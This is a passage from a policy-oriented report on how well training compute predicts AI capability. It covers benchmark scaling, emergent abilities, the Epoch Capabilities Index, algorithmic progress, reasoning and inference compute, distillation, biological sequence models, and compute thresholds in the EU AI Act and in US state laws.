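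Scores on individual benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) rise less steadily with compute than the average over many benchmarks. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports scores on eleven benchmarks for small models trained with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Eight scores rose clearly with compute. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning with two options per question, was still at chance at the highest compute level. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell as compute increased.

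A score that stays at chance is poor evidence that models will never gain the ability. WinoGrande is now so easy that leading models would answer nearly every question correctly. Likewise, a score that stays at zero on a test of a dangerous skill may mean that more compute does not help, or that the models tested so far were all too weak.

#### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero up to about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOP.

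Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 80% of tokens right will get 11% of answers right. A model that gets 90% of tokens right will get 35% of answers right, and one that gets 99% of tokens right will get 90%. Steady progress on tokens then looks like a sudden gain on answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, most of the jump disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

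This probably doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even on metrics that give partial credit.

The dispute is mainly about forecasting. An attacker needs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security hole) to work from beginning to end, so the all-or-nothing score is the realistic measure of the hazard, but a smoother measure may give earlier warning. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits autonomously, while its next major model, Mythos Preview, often succeeded.

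The scoring method alone does not seem to explain that gain. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, reports large improvements on two tests that score exploits differently. ExploitGym gives one point for a working exploit and nothing otherwise, while ExploitBench gives partial credit for each of up to 16 steps towards full control. But the comparison does not include either model's training compute, so it cannot show whether the gain was sudden relative to compute or came from a large increase in compute along a smooth curve.

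### Predicting one task from others

Fitting a scaling law normally means training many models, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 80 models that other developers had already released, an approach they call observational scaling laws. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a single curve from compute to test scores fits these models badly. Ruan and colleagues therefore extracted a few underlying abilities from the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and found that within each model family these abilities rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict scores on harder tasks from these abilities.

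Researchers could use this method to predict some supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and to predict from simpler tests how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The method still needs some models that have begun to succeed, because many different curves fit the data equally well when every model so far scores close to zero.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the benchmark scores that models can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and fitted a curve near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute. Later models stayed within the limits set by earlier ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so a curve fitted to older models would have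 underestimated the scores that later models could reach with the same compute.

An upper limit is more useful to a regulator than an average, because regulators worry about what a skilled developer could build with a given amount of compute. The mathematics result shows that even this limit can become outdated for one skill while still holding for others.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. At first nearly every model fails, and later nearly every model succeeds, so no single benchmark can compare models from very different periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, links many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

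score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 5, GPT-4 (estimated capability 1.60) would score 12% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 96%.

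The capabilities and difficulties are estimated together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of all possible combinations. This is enough because two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. The calculation uses neither training compute nor release dates, so any relationship between capability and compute found later is not built into the estimates.

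The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. In its published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks for each model. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models. A value means little by itself, but readers can translate it into test scores. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, an ECI of about 142. The model scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

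#### Can one number describe a model?

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same kind of subject and 0.68 for benchmarks on different kinds. These figures are somewhat inflated, since almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. *Messier* (2026) provides a partly independent check. It fitted a similar statistical model to a separate collection of agent tasks, and the resulting ranking of AI models agreed with the ECI's.

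The general score also predicts results outside the index. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, which the research organisation METR uses to measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The score accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

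Still, a single capability score leaves out much of the variation between models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, found that one component accounts for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. A weaker second component distinguishes models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and mathematics, as Claude models typically are. Researchers also disagree about how many underlying abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found a single general factor and another that found three.

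The reason scores rise together may be that models have a general ability that improves everything at once, or that developers work on many skills at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees the Claude profile as slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become equally strong in advanced mathematics.

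If one general ability underlies a model's skills, dangerous skills will tend to rise with it even if no developer wants them. If developers build each skill separately, dangerous skills will rise with the general score only where they resemble something developers train for. Writing exploits is close to ordinary programming, which every large developer tries to improve, but growing a virus in a laboratory does not closely resemble anything popular products do.

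### How closely general scores follow compute

Within a family of models built by the same method, Ho and colleagues model capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the method. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. At that average, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39 units, which is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The lowest estimate gives about a quarter of that distance, and the highest a little under half. Each estimate is based on only four models, so k is quite uncertain.

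The relationship between training compute and capability is looser across developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80 to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Over the whole sample, company-specific effects, such as better data or engineering, accounted for 14 to 18% of the differences.

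The figure for compute is so high partly because frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold in these data, a range over which it outweighs nearly everything else. Regulators usually have to compare models that are much closer together, since few people doubt how to classify a model a thousand times above or below a compute threshold. Suppose that compute explains 85% of the variance among models spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a 5,000-fold range. If the other causes of variation stay the same, it would explain only about 30% among models within a single tenfold range.

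The data are also poorest for the best-performing models, which are the ones regulators most need data on. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that the measured trends omit many of these models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates. Newer models also outperform older ones trained with equal compute, which adds scatter to comparisons across years.

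### Cyber and biological capabilities

Cyber skills have risen with general progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with large amounts of inference compute and measured how their success correlated with their release dates, using Kendall's rank correlation. The last column converts this correlation into the share of model pairs in which the newer model did better, ignoring ties.

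| Benchmark | Subject | Rank correlation with release date | Pairs in which the newer model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | Hacking exercises | 0.944 | 97% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 0.867 | 93% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 0.733 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.414 | 71% |
| HealthBench | Answers to health questions | 0.067 | 53% |

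Scores on the hacking exercises followed release date more closely than scores on ordinary software engineering did. However, the number of models seems small. Six models would give a correlation of 0.067 if the newer model did better in 8 of the 15 possible pairs. Release date is also only a rough stand-in for general capability. Still, the HealthBench result is a warning that one skill can stay nearly flat while others improve.

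The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI. The version in its June 2026 analysis combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A model could be ahead of this trend because its hacking ability has outgrown its general ability or because it is better at everything.

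Even over longer periods, the index cannot show whether cyber capability as a whole is growing faster than general capability. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A specialised index can still show a jump by one model, or a developer whose models are unusually strong in one field.

"Cyber capability" also covers several skills, which may not improve together. Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, but finds the evidence on discovering vulnerabilities much less clear. Companies that used the model reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A regulator who knew only the model's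 general score, or even its Cyber ECI, would not see this difference between developing exploits and discovering vulnerabilities.

There is good evidence about models' knowledge of biology, but much less about their practical skill. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks. The best score on the text questions of a difficult virology test rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. GPQA Diamond, which includes graduate-level biology, also has the largest weight in Epoch AI's general component. Biological knowledge therefore seems to rise with general capability, much as other academic knowledge does, but written tests cannot show whether laboratory skill rises at the same rate.

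A general score can miss specialised systems. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. For example, a model trained only to design proteins might fail nearly every general test and still be useful to someone making a toxin.

### Ranking models by compute

If two models were built around the same time by similar methods, the one trained with much more compute will usually be more capable, and probably also better at hacking and at answering questions about biology. Small differences in compute are less informative. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another. At the average slope they found between compute and capability, a threefold difference in compute would produce a gap of about that size. A modest engineering advantage could therefore put the model with less compute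 ahead, though a tenfold difference would be harder to overcome.

The ranking by compute does not hold between models from different periods. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. A model trained this year with 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore be much more capable than one trained with the same amount two years ago.

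Estimating the level of a particular hazard from a ranking also requires a curve that relates general capability to that hazard. Researchers can draw this curve only after some models have begun to succeed. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new and very hard benchmarks, where nearly all scores are close to zero. For a dangerous skill, that error would make the danger seem further away than it is.

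## Why equal training compute can give unequal capability

Two models with the same training compute can differ widely in capability. One developer may have used better methods, divided the compute differently among the stages of training, or copied abilities from an existing model. Users may also run one model for longer or with better tools. These differences mattered less when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. According to an article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, pre-training then took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a more capable model.

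### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. They design networks that waste fewer operations, adjust the parameters more efficiently and choose better training text. Researchers express this algorithmic progress as a yearly factor; at a factor of 3, a developer a year from now could match a current model with a third of the compute. Published estimates of the factor range from about 3 to 60, mostly because they measure different things.

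The lowest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only pre-training, since later training does little for text prediction.

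The middle estimate follows from the benchmark-based capability scale of Ho and another team, on which better methods add about 0.3 units a year and the average slope k is 0.168. To gain 0.3 units from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.3/0.168), or about 6. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, so this factor should be higher than 2.8. The estimate is sensitive to the slope, though, and the highest and lowest of the three slopes measured on Meta's Llama models would give factors of 4.5 and 12, respectively.

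The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, is from an informal analysis that Aaron Scher posted in late 2025. It measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. Followers can read what the leaders have published and train on the leaders' outputs, so they need less compute than someone advancing the frontier by the same amount. Tracking the model that used the least compute at each date also tends to select models whose compute outsiders have underestimated, or whose developers trained them with the benchmark in mind. The estimate is therefore probably too high for capability in general. It is still useful for judging how soon somebody with far less compute could reproduce a dangerous ability, which matters most for how that ability spreads.

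If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln(10)/ln(r) years. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly factor | Time until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP | What it takes after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
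| 60 | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The rate in the bottom row cannot continue for three years. If it did, reproducing a frontier model would take only 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single A100 chip at its rated speed carries out in about two and a half weeks. Nobody seriously expects one old chip to do that. But even at the slowest rate, a capability that now requires training compute at California's threshold will need less than the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

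A regulator could correct for a steady drift by lowering the threshold on a schedule. Epoch AI doubts this would be enough, because developers are also changing which stages of training they use, and nobody has a good understanding of how compute at each stage turns into capability. The drift may not be steady either. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation of the research. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the acceleration is algorithmic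 progress without knowing the compute behind each model. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artefact.

### Reasoning training

In reasoning training, a developer uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and has the model write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The model gets better at breaking a task down, checking its work and dropping approaches that fail. It already has most of the necessary knowledge from pre-training, which is probably why a small amount of extra computation has such a large effect.

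Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, at its "high" setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. The reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. GPQA Diamond accuracy had previously risen by 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, so another 10% of pre-training would have added about half a point. A gain of 29 points would have required about 260 times the compute, if the trend held that far.

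These figures are partly guesswork. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, and Epoch AI is not certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. o1 also had extra training and spent longer on each question, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of training more clearly. It started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, and its reinforcement learning used about a fifth of the compute of pre-training. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 10% to 71% in 8,000 training steps. Total training compute rose from about 3.3 to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model stayed well below the EU's threshold.

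Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the originators of scaling laws, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pre-training loss barely reflects reinforcement learning. His comparison of four OpenAI models appears below, with figures from the Chinese technology site IT之家's article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The scores are from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

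| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, has an interest in the argument because OpenAI had proposed limits on loss that Anthropic might have to agree to. But OpenAI also concedes that reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering the loss.

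The contrast also holds for training compute. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much pre-training compute as the generation before it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and OpenAI retired it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's published index, and Epoch AI has estimated that it used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, this was possible because OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base and drew 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. The nearly equal losses in the table fit this account.

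Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year on the Epoch AI index, while the best reasoning models went from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025. This slightly overstates the reasoning models' rate of improvement because the series begins with o1-mini, a small model. Starting from the full o1 in December 2024, the rate is still about 9 or 10 points a year.

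Reasoning training probably will not keep giving such a high return on compute. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, accuracy on AIME rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for answering each question (inference), but the slope for reinforcement learning was about half as steep. A hundred times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, so the same gain from reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. Developers could make such increases only while reasoning training used a tiny part of their total compute. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would match it in about four to seven months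 and could then grow only as fast as total compute. Total training compute may then become a somewhat better guide to capability again, provided that regulators count the reinforcement learning and developers settle on similar proportions of it to pre-training.

### Inference compute

A model's performance can improve after training if users use more computation on each task. The simplest way is to let the model reason for longer. Another is to ask for many answers and keep the best. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model with a 5% success rate has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 99% chance in 90.

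A model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time, so its repeated attempts are not independent. Repetition also helps only a user who can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer system can often check easily, by running each attempted exploit on a copy of the target. Someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks and scarce materials to find out whether one answer was right. Extra inference compute is therefore likely to increase some cyber risks more than biological ones.

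A single task can require a model to generate a lot of text. OpenAI's o4-mini produced some 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. But a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need only about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to generate that many tokens, a millionth of the compute Meta used to train it. A well-funded user could use a thousand times as much compute on one problem and still use far less than it takes to train a model.

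The number of tokens needed to reach a given score also falls quickly. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached about the same FrontierMath score with 5 million tokens, almost nine times fewer. The saving in FLOP could be larger or smaller, because different models use different numbers of operations per token. Still, an ability that requires an expensive setting at release may become affordable for ordinary users within a year.

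Tools can make a model more capable without any further training. In Epoch AI's comparison, o3 did considerably better with software tools than without them. Anthropic's Claude Code made a general model much better at programming by connecting it to files, databases and other programs. The model's training compute is the same with or without these tools.

In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that capability comes from larger pre-training runs, while companies were turning to reasoning at inference. *Beyond Training* finds that the compute thresholds of the EU and the former US executive order do not address inference. It also suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference compute, though it gives no measurement for this. Such a hundredfold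 reduction in training compute is conceivable on mathematics problems with checkable answers, but longer reasoning cannot replace training on tasks that depend on knowledge the model never learned.

### Distillation and better data

Distillation lets a developer use an earlier model (the teacher) to help train a new one (the student). Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next, while the teacher can supply a probability for each candidate token, so the student learns more from each example. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and, according to Epoch AI, about 3% of the training compute. These figures may not apply to current models, because BERT could analyse text but hardly write it. Meta has since used distillation to train the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth.

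A teacher model can also write training text for a student model, which the counting rules for synthetic data cover. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took compute equal to about 25% of that used for pre-training, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, went further and used models to generate whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. A model can also gain ability from reward models, which score its answers during reinforcement learning. With good scoring, the same number of training steps can improve the model far more.

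Distillation is better at spreading capabilities than at creating them. The student model depends on an already trained teacher model, which usually took much more compute, and it tends to match the teacher only on the kinds of task it was trained on. Distillation still weakens a compute threshold, because once a capable teacher is available for download or through a paid service, another developer can acquire part of its ability in a training run too small for a regulator to notice.

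The quality of ordinary data also matters. Duplicate pages use up compute and teach the model little, so developers remove them along with spam and badly written text. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) cites a series of papers in which such cleaning improved models without more compute. It also notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model 22 times its size. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND formula, training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama, so the better model used less than a fifth as much compute.

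### Small biological models

Most of a general-purpose model's training is on subjects unrelated to any particular hazard, so a model trained only on DNA or protein sequences can become useful to a biologist with far less compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, allowed for this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

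Evo, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, has 7 billion parameters. Its developers used roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to train it on about 300 billion letters of DNA. The largest version of its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion letters in training, using about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

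These viruses cannot infect people, and Evo's developers excluded all viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from the training data. King's team also included experts with a well-equipped laboratory. Such a model gives no instructions and would be of little help to a novice. The experiment does show that a model trained with about one eight-thousandth of California's compute threshold can help design a working virus. The risk would come mainly from skilled people, who are few but need less help with the remaining steps. A general compute threshold low enough to cover Evo would also cover many ordinary language models, which is a good reason to treat biological models separately.

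### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took much less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much. IT之家 summarised his posts in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026).

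He named no models and gave no totals or method of counting. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted synthetic data or the compute behind teacher models, and either could matter for a model near the threshold. No outside body has checked the claim.

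In early 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though it expected future models to be much bigger (Willison 2025). This is plausible, although Anthropic had reasons to say it. The claim advertises the company's efficiency and supports its proposal to lower the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. But McCandlish expects that a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and a company seeking to avoid regulation would be unlikely to argue for one.

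Outside estimates had been higher. One forum writer, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, put a current frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same writer had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and, after the disclosure, considered about a quarter of that. He also pointed out that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for a much higher total for the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest. This is the statement's most important gap for judging thresholds, because new dangers would be most likely to appear first in those models.

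### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker's 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues against compute thresholds because the relation between training compute and risk is unstable. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, at the time. The same amount of compute can produce different amounts of capability depending on data, training methods and network design, all of which keep changing. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, changed this relation in 2017, and another invention could do so again. Risk also depends on things that compute does not measure, such as what the training data contained, where people use the model and how much work its developer put into safety.

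Cohere says that thresholds in other fields, such as birth weight as a guide to an infant's health, have better evidence behind them than compute thresholds do. The example also supports defenders of compute thresholds, who want a filter that prompts closer examination. Many small babies are healthy, and doctors respond to a low weight by looking more closely.

Some of the evidence for Hooker's view is weaker than it looks. Cohere notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images in 2012, and that a year later researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips. But graphics chips perform far more operations per second, so the saving was mainly in hardware, and the number of operations may not have changed much. Several other examples compare models by size rather than training compute. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, performed worse than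 much smaller models, but it had processed only about 366 billion tokens. Its training compute was around 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about half that of Llama 3 8B. The Falcon comparison is better evidence because the weaker model had used more training compute.

Lennart Heim and others reply that a threshold can work without a constant relation between compute and capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A better method lets more people reach an existing capability, but the developers with the most compute can also use it to reach new ones. In the earlier formula, C = k × ln(F) + b, a better method raises b for everyone. The difference between two developers stays at k × ln(F₁/F₂), so one with ten times the compute remains about 0.39 units ahead. New dangers should then appear first in the models trained with the most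 compute. At the three lower rates in the table above, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need 0.8 to 2.1 years to reach the same capability, and governments could use that time to prepare.

The argument that equal training compute gives equal capability holds only if both developers have the same methods and use their compute equally well. OpenAI's own models did not meet the second condition. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had far more pre-training than o1 but scored lower, even though o1 had come out two months earlier. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs would have been looking at the wrong model just as reasoning training produced the biggest jump in capability in years. The mismatch was fairly short-lived, since every leading developer soon adopted reasoning training, but o1 reached the public before it ended.

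Events in 2026 support Heim's side more than those of the year before. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after it moved to a model with a pre-training loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. It attributes part of the improvement to investment in compute. Better pre-training again coincided with new abilities, as the reply predicts. However, OpenAI published no operation counts, and a lower loss can come from better methods as well as from more compute.

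If accurate, McCandlish's statement contradicts the idea that 10²⁶ FLOP marks the frontier, because models trained with less compute were advancing it. The statement is still consistent with the claim that the models trained with the most compute gain new abilities first. If Mythos used several times 10²⁶ FLOP and its new abilities appeared later in smaller Claude models, that is the order Heim would expect. If Mythos was also below 10²⁶, or if a model trained with little compute was the first to show a dangerous skill, Hooker's case would be much stronger. Anthropic has not released the figures needed to settle this.

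Compute is still quite a good way to tell companies apart. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which only a handful of firms could match. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $140 million, or about 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Most of the rest must go to serving customers, experiments, and other training. The experiments produce better algorithms, so a company with a large budget can get more capability from the same training compute.

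This suggests a version of the reply that better fits the evidence, in which new capabilities come first from the developers with the most total compute. Epoch AI expects them to keep arising "at the top of compute spend" and mentions regulating organisations as one alternative to regulating models. Total compute spending is also a flawed proxy, because a company with many customers needs a lot of compute just to serve them. It would also miss small developers who distil or fine-tune someone else's model, and laboratories that train biological models on a modest budget.

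## Training-compute thresholds in law and treaty proposals

Lawmakers who rely on training compute have to set a threshold and keep it for years, although developers can get more capability from the same compute each year. This matters less for a rule that only requires a report than for one that bans models above the threshold, so a reporting rule can use a rougher proxy. Existing laws mostly require reports, tests and safety plans, while some proposed treaties would ban training above a set amount of compute.

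### The thresholds in law

The table gives the main legal thresholds as of December 2026.

| Measure | Threshold | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | In force; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
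| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports; published safety frameworks from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Signed in July 2026 |

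The executive order also required reports on any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. According to Heim and Koessler, an early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", which would face stricter security requirements.

#### The European presumption

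The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model, because of some special characteristic, does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties for models with systemic risk apply.

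The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on capability benchmarks, reach in the European market, and the number of registered users. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

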